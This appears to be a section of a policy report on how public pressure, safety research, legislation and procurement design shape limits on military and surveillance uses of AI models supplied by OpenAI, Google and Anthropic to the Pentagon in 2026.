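A lab's public statement can reach people who have some power over the lab or the government, even though it can't block a request on a classified network. Employees can resign, customers can switch to a competitor, and legislators can hold hearings. They can do this without a security clearance or a contractual right, but they need a standard to compare the lab's conduct with, and a published red line provides one. The best evidence that this pressure works is OpenAI's change to its Pentagon agreement in March 2026.

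### How OpenAI came to amend its agreement

The pressure began before OpenAI announced a deal. By February 27, the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They asked both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google.

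OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's two red lines, so critics could judge the contract against his position. OpenAI published excerpts of the contract on Saturday. The surveillance clause mostly repeated existing law and did not mention personal data bought from brokers.

Altman defended the deal in a public question-and-answer session on X that weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Some of his staff were unconvinced. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On Monday a handful of protesters chalked messages on the sidewalk outside the company's headquarters, including "Change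 the contract please" (The Atlantic, 2026, *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying*).

Users reacted too. On Saturday Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the US, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% in a day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action.

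These numbers probably exaggerate the damage. The 295% is an increase over the previous day, and without the number of uninstalls, it doesn't show how many users left. QuitGPT's total included people who had only shared a message or registered on its website, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. The analytics firm Similarweb cautioned that Claude's growth may have had other causes. Some people calling for a boycott also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. ChatGPT was still right behind Claude in the rankings.

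On Monday, March 2, OpenAI announced its ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercially bought data. Tillipman attributes the change to the public backlash rather than any formal legal or governance review. The timing supports her explanation. The content does too, because Anthropic had reportedly sought similar protections and bought data was a well-known gap in the law.

The backlash therefore very probably improved the contract, but it is less clear whether it changed what the Pentagon would do. OpenAI said the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning to use the company's models for it. If so, the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to most of the concession. The sentence on bought data may matter more, since legal experts believe agencies can currently buy such data lawfully. But the Pentagon still interprets the clause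 in practice, and the word "intentionally" gives it room to do so in its own favor. OpenAI also publicized the language before it was binding. The two sides had not signed the revised agreement by the morning of March 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

The pressure had no visible effect on the other red line, autonomous weapons. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance language a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not address those weapons. Some OpenAI employees also wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract and report back to concerned staff, but the public has still seen only excerpts. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 10 the joint letter had nearly 900 signatures and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left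 over the controversy.

### The Google protests of 2018 and 2026

Google's employees achieved much more than an amendment in 2018, when their protest persuaded the company to give up Project Maven. A similar protest in 2026 failed.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage | A proposed agreement to put Gemini on classified networks |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 at first; about 1,000 a week later |
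| Demand | End the work on Maven | Refuse all classified military work |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse and published its weapons pledge | Google signed the agreement |

More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the protest letter that Google employees sent to Sundar Pichai on April 27, 2026, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Earlier that year, more than 100 of Google's AI employees had written to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking the company to adopt Anthropic's red lines, The Decoder reported. Google went ahead with the contract anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

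Employees may have less power than they did. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave this explanation in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). She said layoffs had weakened workers' position and that, after Maven, Google had shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made organizing harder. An anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

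Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it risked losing a contract, but by 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Google had also become more involved in defense. By April it had deployed Gemini to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. An employee petition had to outweigh all of this, and about 1,000 signatures were a much weaker threat than the 4,000 in 2018, when the company was much smaller.

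The size of the demand also matters. Google could satisfy the 2018 protesters by letting one contract expire, but meeting the 2026 letter's demand would require it to give up a whole category of business. OpenAI's critics got a result within days partly because the company could answer one of their main complaints by adding two sentences.

Google's deal also received less outside scrutiny than OpenAI's, even though its reported terms were weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called this "disappointing". One likely reason is that OpenAI had published contract language for lawyers to criticize, while Google's wording came out through a leak. The DeepMind researcher suspected that people had also started to accept such deals as normal.

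Several employees have since left. Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who called the contract's limits "aspirational", had drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts, but he writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that it was not evaluated. A Google director resigned in June over the military contracts, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October. She said she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). There is no sign that these departures changed the agreement, and they removed some of the people most likely to object to the next one.

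Other DeepMind employees in the UK are seeking formal bargaining power. They want Google to end military use of its AI, restore its weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% supported seeking union recognition in a vote limited to Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind.

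In May, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. On November 12, the two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which could cover about 1,000 staff (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Even recognition might give them little say over military work. Google said the request it rejected was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). A recognized union could still raise military work and would be harder to ignore than a petition, but Google might not have to negotiate about its customers.

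### From a safety paper to a military decision

Safety papers influence decisions less visibly than protests do. A finding about a model's reliability affects how a military uses the model only if someone there takes the finding into account.

Published safety findings affect how a model is used most directly by informing the buyer's own tests. For example, a lab might report in a system card that its model sometimes presents guesses as facts when it summarizes long files. A Pentagon tester can then give the model long intelligence files with missing information and count how often it fills the gaps with guesses stated as facts. If this happens too often, the tester can recommend rejecting the model, limiting it to shorter files or having an analyst check every summary.

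The Pentagon's evaluations of new models already compare a model's answers with baselines and human responses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, so they could include such a test. But the tester has to know about the finding, and a superior has to accept the recommendation. The error rate in the published card may also not apply to Claude Gov if it was measured on commercial Claude.

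Rules on weapons testing could give a finding more force. Directive 3000.09, as OpenAI's contract describes it, requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be tested under realistic conditions before deployment. An official who wanted a slower rollout could point to a published failure and ask whether anyone had tested for it. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it probably doesn't help much when a model only summarizes intelligence for people to read. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may also be able to waive the directive's requirements.

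Documentation rules help mostly with civilian agencies. A purchasing officer can ask for a system card, but no one is obliged to act on it. Civilian agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, so an outsider could notice that an agency was using a model for a task at which its developer considered it unreliable. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are other national-security uses, as Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) note in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. Auditors have found some inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

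Influencing legislators is the slowest route, but potentially the most effective. A member of Congress can cite a safety paper when questioning officials at a hearing or arguing for a bill. If the bill became law, it would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from.

Amodei argued directly to the Pentagon that, based on Anthropic's training and testing, Claude was not safe for either of the uses the company had ruled out. Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns. That did not address the technical argument, because a competitor's silence is not evidence that its model can choose targets reliably. Nothing in the court's account indicates that the Pentagon tested Claude on either use to check Amodei's claim.

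Still, Hegseth had some reason to be wary of a ban based on test results, because those results describe today's model, while a contract might last for years.

The Pentagon then used a similar technical point against the company. Amodei had treated unreliability as a reason to restrict how the military used Claude, but Michael used it in his risk memo as a reason to exclude the company as a supplier. A lab that is frank about its models' failures can't control which conclusion a customer draws.

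The public record of the 2026 dispute contains no case in which a published safety result led the Pentagon to restrict or delay a deployment. Such a case could easily go unreported, since a tester might read a system card, find a problem and quietly recommend another model. In the one recent case where a lab's briefings preceded a change in government use, use increased. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos before offering it outside the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA then reportedly began deploying it. The court's account doesn't establish that the briefings caused this, and the briefings were private rather than published.

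### Detecting AI use from public documents

Public pressure also depends on knowing what a government does with AI. Critics of OpenAI could analyze its contract language, but they had no way to observe how the Pentagon used its models. Atkinson and O'Bryan tested a way to learn something about government use without anyone's cooperation. They compare it to how the economist Armen Alchian used share prices in 1954 to infer that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

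The study covered 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese government-related sources. Documents from 2021, before large language models were widely available, served as a baseline for those from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, split each document into sections, classified each section as AI-written or not, and calculated the fraction of the text that it flagged.

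The share of writing flagged as AI-generated was near zero for all ten sources in 2021. By 2026, four showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average flagged share was 5% for the US sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). The highest US figure was 10%, for *Military Review*, a US Army journal. DARPA's news releases averaged 8%, but the true figure could be close to zero because there were only 13 documents from 2026. The White House science office's releases and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, showed no sign of AI writing. The highest Chinese figure was 13%, for the country's internet regulator.

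The method is cheap, and journalists or campaigners could repeat it every month. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that people can evade detectors, that detectors may work less well in Chinese than in English, and that differences between types of document can distort comparisons between countries. Pangram helped fund the study, although they chose its detector because independent evaluations had rated it the best commercial option.

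The larger problem for a lab's red lines is that the method can suggest somebody used AI to write an article about Army doctrine, but can't yet identify which company's model they used. It also can't detect a model that searches location records or ranks targets, because agencies don't publish the results of that work. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using the method to decide where to look more closely, for example by searching procurement records or interviewing officials.

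### Hardening the other side

Public statements can make an agreement harder to reach. According to the District Court, the private talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon stayed respectful, and the record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Both Michael and Amodei complained in emails about "noise" in the press. In a later memo, Michael held this publicity against Anthropic.

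Officials also contributed to this. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei objected to public comments by senior officials. Once both sides had stated their positions publicly, either would have looked weak if it gave way. A deal probably remained possible despite the publicity, since Michael still thought they were "very close" on March 4. The publicity seems to have increased the penalties more than it widened the disagreement. This is consistent with the District Court's finding of retaliation, though the D.C. Circuit blamed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

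The penalties may also make safety research less candid. In a brief to the court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology's risks. If a lab expects a customer to treat an admitted flaw as disloyalty, it has a reason to describe the flaw vaguely or leave it out.

### Reassurance without restraint

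A statement can also reduce pressure on a lab without changing how anyone uses its models. Researchers call this ethics washing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term to cases in which ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The company then uses its principles mainly for communications, while product plans and partnerships determine what it does. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) similarly describes companies that announce ethical principles to win public approval, without enforceable measures or transparent accountability. It warns that they can eventually lose the trust they wanted.

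With these definitions, outsiders can check whether anything enforceable supports the statement. Judging by the reported text, Google does badly, because Bullock found no contractual guarantee behind its public opposition to domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI does better after its amendment, although outsiders can't verify how its safeguards work. Anthropic accepted heavy penalties to keep its two limits, so it is implausible to call them ethics washing.

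Neither paper's definition shows that statements reassure people. OpenAI's experience suggests that they can do the opposite. It announced its red lines with part of the contract, and critics used the contract to argue that the red lines were weak. Google disclosed less, accepted looser terms and faced a smaller backlash. A lab that wanted to avoid a backlash could reasonably conclude that it should publish its principles but not its contracts.

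## Who should set the limits on government use, and could law do it?

Anthropic's executives, OpenAI's users and Google's employees all tried to influence how the Pentagon uses AI, though none of them were elected. The Pentagon's supporters see that as a basic objection to letting suppliers set limits. Their critics reply that voters have had little say either, because Congress has not decided which military uses of AI to allow.

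### The case for elected governments

People can support government control without much trust in the Pentagon, because voters can remove a president who misuses military force and Congress can question officials or cut their funding. The public can't remove a lab's chief executive. Thayer argues that "those most accountable to the American people" should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". He particularly objects to a company benefiting from being built into military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations.

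A general right for suppliers to restrict the government also has to work for companies whose values differ from Anthropic's. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, imagines a new administration in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil-rights enforcement. Many people who welcome Anthropic's limits would resent that refusal, but the same right would protect both.

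Accountability is weaker in practice than this argument suggests. Voters can't punish misuse they never hear about, and they rarely hear about misuse on classified networks. A lab also doesn't govern anyone by declining to sell. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) calls the dispute essentially a procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy, companies decide what to sell, and neither is wrong to take a position.

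### The case for a supplier's limits

Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough. Castro points out that contractors in fields from aerospace to cybersecurity also routinely attach safety standards, testing requirements and operating limits to their products. A product's maker has usually seen more of its failures than the buyer has.

But a lab doesn't know what the military will face without its model. A ship's captain under attack may reasonably prefer a system that sometimes makes mistakes to no defense at all, and a lab has no special expertise in judging risk in war. If a model is unreliable, the lab has a strong reason to warn the Pentagon and a fair reason not to supply the model for that purpose, but a weaker claim to make the final decision.

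Anthropic's limit on surveillance depends more on a claim about the law, which is that existing rules failed to foresee what AI can do with data the government already obtains lawfully. Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported this claim in detail in a March 2026 court filing, ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They describe several purchases by parts of the Pentagon:

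- The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data.
- US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them to other places.
- Military customers bought data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to put its code in their apps. The apps included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.

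Before AI, the number of analysts an agency had limited what it could do with large amounts of data. The ACLU and CDT point out that even when purchased location trails have no names attached, AI can match them with other records to identify the phones' owners in large numbers. An agency can therefore learn far more from a purchase that was already legal.

The groups argue that no federal statute stops an agency from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The ACLU and CDT say intelligence agencies take a narrow view of how far the Constitution protects data that people share with companies.

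This is good evidence that a promise to stay within the law still allows a lot of surveillance, but it does not prove that a lab should set the missing limits. The ACLU and CDT praised Anthropic's limits and defended its right to argue for them, which is different from arguing that a company should decide what intelligence agencies may do. Their brief also left out autonomous weapons.

### Is an AI model like an F-35?

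Rozenshtein writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. The comparison is persuasive about missions, but it makes supplier restrictions seem more unusual than they are.

Software companies normally license their products rather than sell them, and the licenses often restrict use. Apple's iTunes license bars using the program to develop nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Amazon stated in its terms for Lumberyard, a video-game engine, that the engine was not intended for military use in live combat. Under its own purchasing rules, the Pentagon must accept the licenses that companies customarily offer the public, unless they conflict with procurement law or don't meet its needs.

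Companies mostly write such clauses to comply with export law or to avoid liability when a product fails, and few expect to enforce them against an army. These examples show that a restriction on use is an ordinary contract term, but not that governments ordinarily let a supplier rule out a category of lawful missions for moral reasons.

Even after selling the F-35 to the military, Lockheed Martin has some power over it as a customer. The company can't forbid a mission, but a dispute with it could eventually ground aircraft. The military has long depended on contractors to maintain the F-35, partly because it lacks some of the technical data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated December 8, has a section on carrying out government auditors' recommendations about that data.

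A language model also differs from an aircraft because its maker has to decide how it responds to requests. Rozenshtein objects to companies "unilaterally constraining the government through product design", but even training a model to help with every request is a design choice. The government can reasonably ask what choices a lab has made and reject a model it dislikes, but it can't expect a model with no built-in behavior.

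### What the UN expects of a company

International standards support neither a supplier that simply defers to its customer nor one that directs the customer's operations. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. Many large companies have adopted them as policy, although they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly.

Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human-rights abuses. It should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to them. These relationships explicitly include those with states. A lab therefore has some responsibility for what a government customer does with its model, and complying with national law does not fully meet that responsibility.

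What the company should do depends on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm:

1. If the company has leverage, it should use it.
2. If it has too little, it should look for ways to get more, for example by offering incentives or working with other companies.
3. If it can't get enough, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm that leaving would do to human rights.

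A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. The more severe the abuse, the less time it should wait for a change before deciding whether to leave.

Anthropic's conduct broadly fits these steps, since it negotiated and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Google's conduct fits less well. If reports of its contract are accurate, Google agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request and accepted that it had no veto, which reduced its leverage before any problem arose. OpenAI could argue that it gains leverage by staying, but it would need evidence that its safeguards and staff affect what the Pentagon does.

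The principles are most useful for surveillance, because tracking a whole population's movements very probably violates the right to privacy. They are less useful for weapons. A strike that complies with the laws of war is not automatically a human-rights abuse, so the principles do not support a general refusal to help with targeting. They also depend on a company being able to investigate how customers use its products, which a lab often can't do on a classified network.

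### Why Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide

Rozenshtein accepts that Anthropic may set conditions on its product and that the military must control how it uses its tools. He thinks the two principles are compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy elsewhere and doesn't punish the company for refusing. But if the Pentagon buys elsewhere, the public has no lasting protection, because another supplier will provide a model without the limits. He concludes that only legislation can survive a change of supplier or president.

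Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions, or what companies must build into the systems they sell. It could also require more public reporting. Castro reaches a similar conclusion and adds that if contract pressure can remove a safeguard, people will treat every safeguard as negotiable.

Their proposal does not guarantee the limits that Anthropic wants. Rozenshtein notes that Congress could also forbid companies to build certain things into their models, and those could include refusals. A majority in Congress might decide that AI analysis of public posts is a legitimate way to find threats, or that autonomous weapons would save lives. A lab that disagreed could still decline to sell to the government, but it could no longer say that legislators had not considered the question.

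### A directive the Pentagon can rewrite

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy. It requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person does not have to approve every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that a person might assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which could then operate by itself.

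The directive adds two rounds of senior review for autonomous weapons that need approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development, and a slightly different group must approve it again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it. Congress has mostly required officials to report what they do. Officials must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, notify them of each waiver within 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons they approve and deploy. Legislators would therefore learn if the Pentagon weakened the directive, but these requirements don't stop it from doing so.

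On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on September 3, and there is no readily available public record of a new version.

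In the same memorandum, Trump rescinded a Biden administration national-security memorandum and its associated guidance, including a 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The current administration may not want to remove that control, but the president was able to end the written ban on his own.

Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The ban adds little to existing law, and the memorandum explicitly creates no right to sue over a violation.

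### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI in June. Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. Adam Schiff's *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements. Both went to the Armed Services Committee. Representative Don Beyer's July draft, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), concerns human command responsibility.

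Such ideas have their best chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress passes one every year. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. Most of the language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

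The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added specific requirements. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

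The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would allow lethal autonomous warfare under specified controls, whereas Anthropic wanted to exclude it until models became reliable enough. The committee's rule is weaker than Anthropic's, but it would apply whichever lab supplied the model.

On surveillance, the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That sounds broader than any lab's contract, since it doesn't depend on whether the surveillance is "mass" or "intentional". But the Arms Control Association considers its protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. The exceptions and definitions would matter a great deal, because the Pentagon has legitimate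 reasons to investigate spies on American soil.

The House committee's draft asked for less. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House had failed to strengthen requirements for human control.

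The Senate committee sent its draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly voted against the draft despite its AI rules, which would effectively override a looser version of Directive 3000.09 if they became law.

The defense act was still a bill on December 8, so the June rules do not yet bind anyone. The U.S. House text of that date refers to a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators from the two chambers normally explain a compromise. If that text passed, Congress would send it to the president rather than the June drafts, and negotiators often weaken or drop a committee's proposals.

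### What a statute could and couldn't do

If the Senate committee's rules became law, the defense secretary could not repeal them, and they would remain in force even if a lab lost its contract. But the Pentagon would still be the one applying them, and "appropriate" judgment leaves officials a lot of discretion. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft did not directly address the existing waiver process. It is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use waivers.

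Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a more precise standard, according to Axios. Its "five-second rule" would give a person at least a few seconds to consider a decision, since anyone with less time may just approve the machine's recommendation. Inspectors could test that requirement, but it could be dangerous on a ship facing many fast-moving attackers, so Congress would have to decide whether defensive systems need an exception.

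Testing is another weak point. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A legal requirement for rigorous tests would achieve much less if the office had too few people to run them.

Congress can also be slow. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, but gave it until June 2027 to do so and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues warn that labs release new models many times a year. They also note that the definition of a major system excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year, even though a small team could use a powerful model for very consequential decisions.

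Secrecy limits courts as well as labs. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them or certainly would. A person whose phone records a model had searched would often face the same obstacle. Congressional committees, by contrast, can receive classified reports, summon officials and withhold money. A surveillance ban that required regular reports to those committees would therefore be much stronger than one that relied on victims to sue.

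The defense act mainly governs the Pentagon, so a ban in it might not cover other agencies. The ACLU and CDT report that immigration authorities, the FBI and the tax service also buy Americans' data. Covering them too would probably require a general law on government data purchases.

### Could labs agree on the same limits?

Labs could adopt the same limits to try to stop the Pentagon from playing them off against one another. Two recent sets of shared commitments suggest the labs are far from doing so.

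The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor might check whether a lab follows its own procedures, but none of these measures limits what the Pentagon may do with a model.

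Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common risk limits. None of these reported promises restricts military use. Even if the call did cover military use, it could not bind the Pentagon or Google, one of its main suppliers, because neither the US government nor Google signed. A lab would also struggle to share an alert about an incident on a classified network.

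A more useful agreement would have every lab put the same short clause in its government contracts, such as a ban on analyzing Americans' purchased location data without a warrant. The Pentagon could not avoid the clause by changing suppliers. It would also know the rule in advance, which would answer its complaint about having to learn each company's preferences.

A single defector could undo the arrangement, because it would win the business the others refused. Open-weight models would also weaken it. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and, where commercial products don't meet their needs, to customize or develop their own. The Pentagon might accept a somewhat weaker model to avoid the clause.

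Labs that jointly set limits on government use would also risk violating antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Labs could argue that they were protecting privacy rather than seeking higher prices, but they would still be competitors agreeing on terms for a government customer. Asking Congress together for the same rule would be safer, since antitrust law generally exempts joint lobbying.

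The government could also punish labs that acted together. Trump ordered agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including when they work as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Cutting off every leading lab would hurt the Pentagon badly, so a large group would be safer than Anthropic was alone. But each lab would have to trust the others not to settle first.

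### Making suppliers replaceable

The government's own remedy is to avoid depending on any one lab. Trump gave national-security agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House blamed the previous administration for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies".

Agencies must also ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This could conflict with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its filters, because a filter that blocks a request prevents one use of the model. The White House described the rule in the fact sheet as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". On that reading, OpenAI could keep filters that the Pentagon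 had approved but would have less freedom to tighten them later.

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose making suppliers replaceable by having the state own the software around the model. One or more commercial models would produce summaries or options in a common format. The state's software would choose which model to use, check the output against the military's rules, send difficult cases to people and record each step. A model's output could never trigger an attack by itself. If a lab withdrew its model, the military could switch to another and keep the same rules and records.

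They did not build or test their proposal. Replacing a model is also harder than the design implies, because a new one makes different mistakes and needs new tests. The state's software could not fully control refusals either, since these can be built into the model's weights. Even so, the proposal is a more proportionate response to a supplier's objections than punishing the supplier. The Pentagon would keep control of its operations, and a lab could leave without endangering anyone.

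The drawback is that labs would lose most of their leverage. The public might also lose protection, depending on what the government demanded from the competing suppliers. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and testing procedures. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), an article for West Point's Lieber Institute, suggests making compliance with the laws of war a condition for bidding and giving extra credit for features such as auditability. Its author, Anke Allenhöfer, who works for a defense technology company, sees this as useful until binding rules exist, and as a way to add detail to them afterwards.

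State-owned software could also make a statute easier to enforce. The Senate committee wanted systems to keep records of how they select targets, and software of the kind Wei and Shu propose would record which model the military used, what it produced and who approved the result. Cleared congressional staff or an inspector general could examine those records without relying on a lab to report a violation. Congress would have to guarantee that access by law, because otherwise the Pentagon would write the rules, run the software and decide who could see the records.
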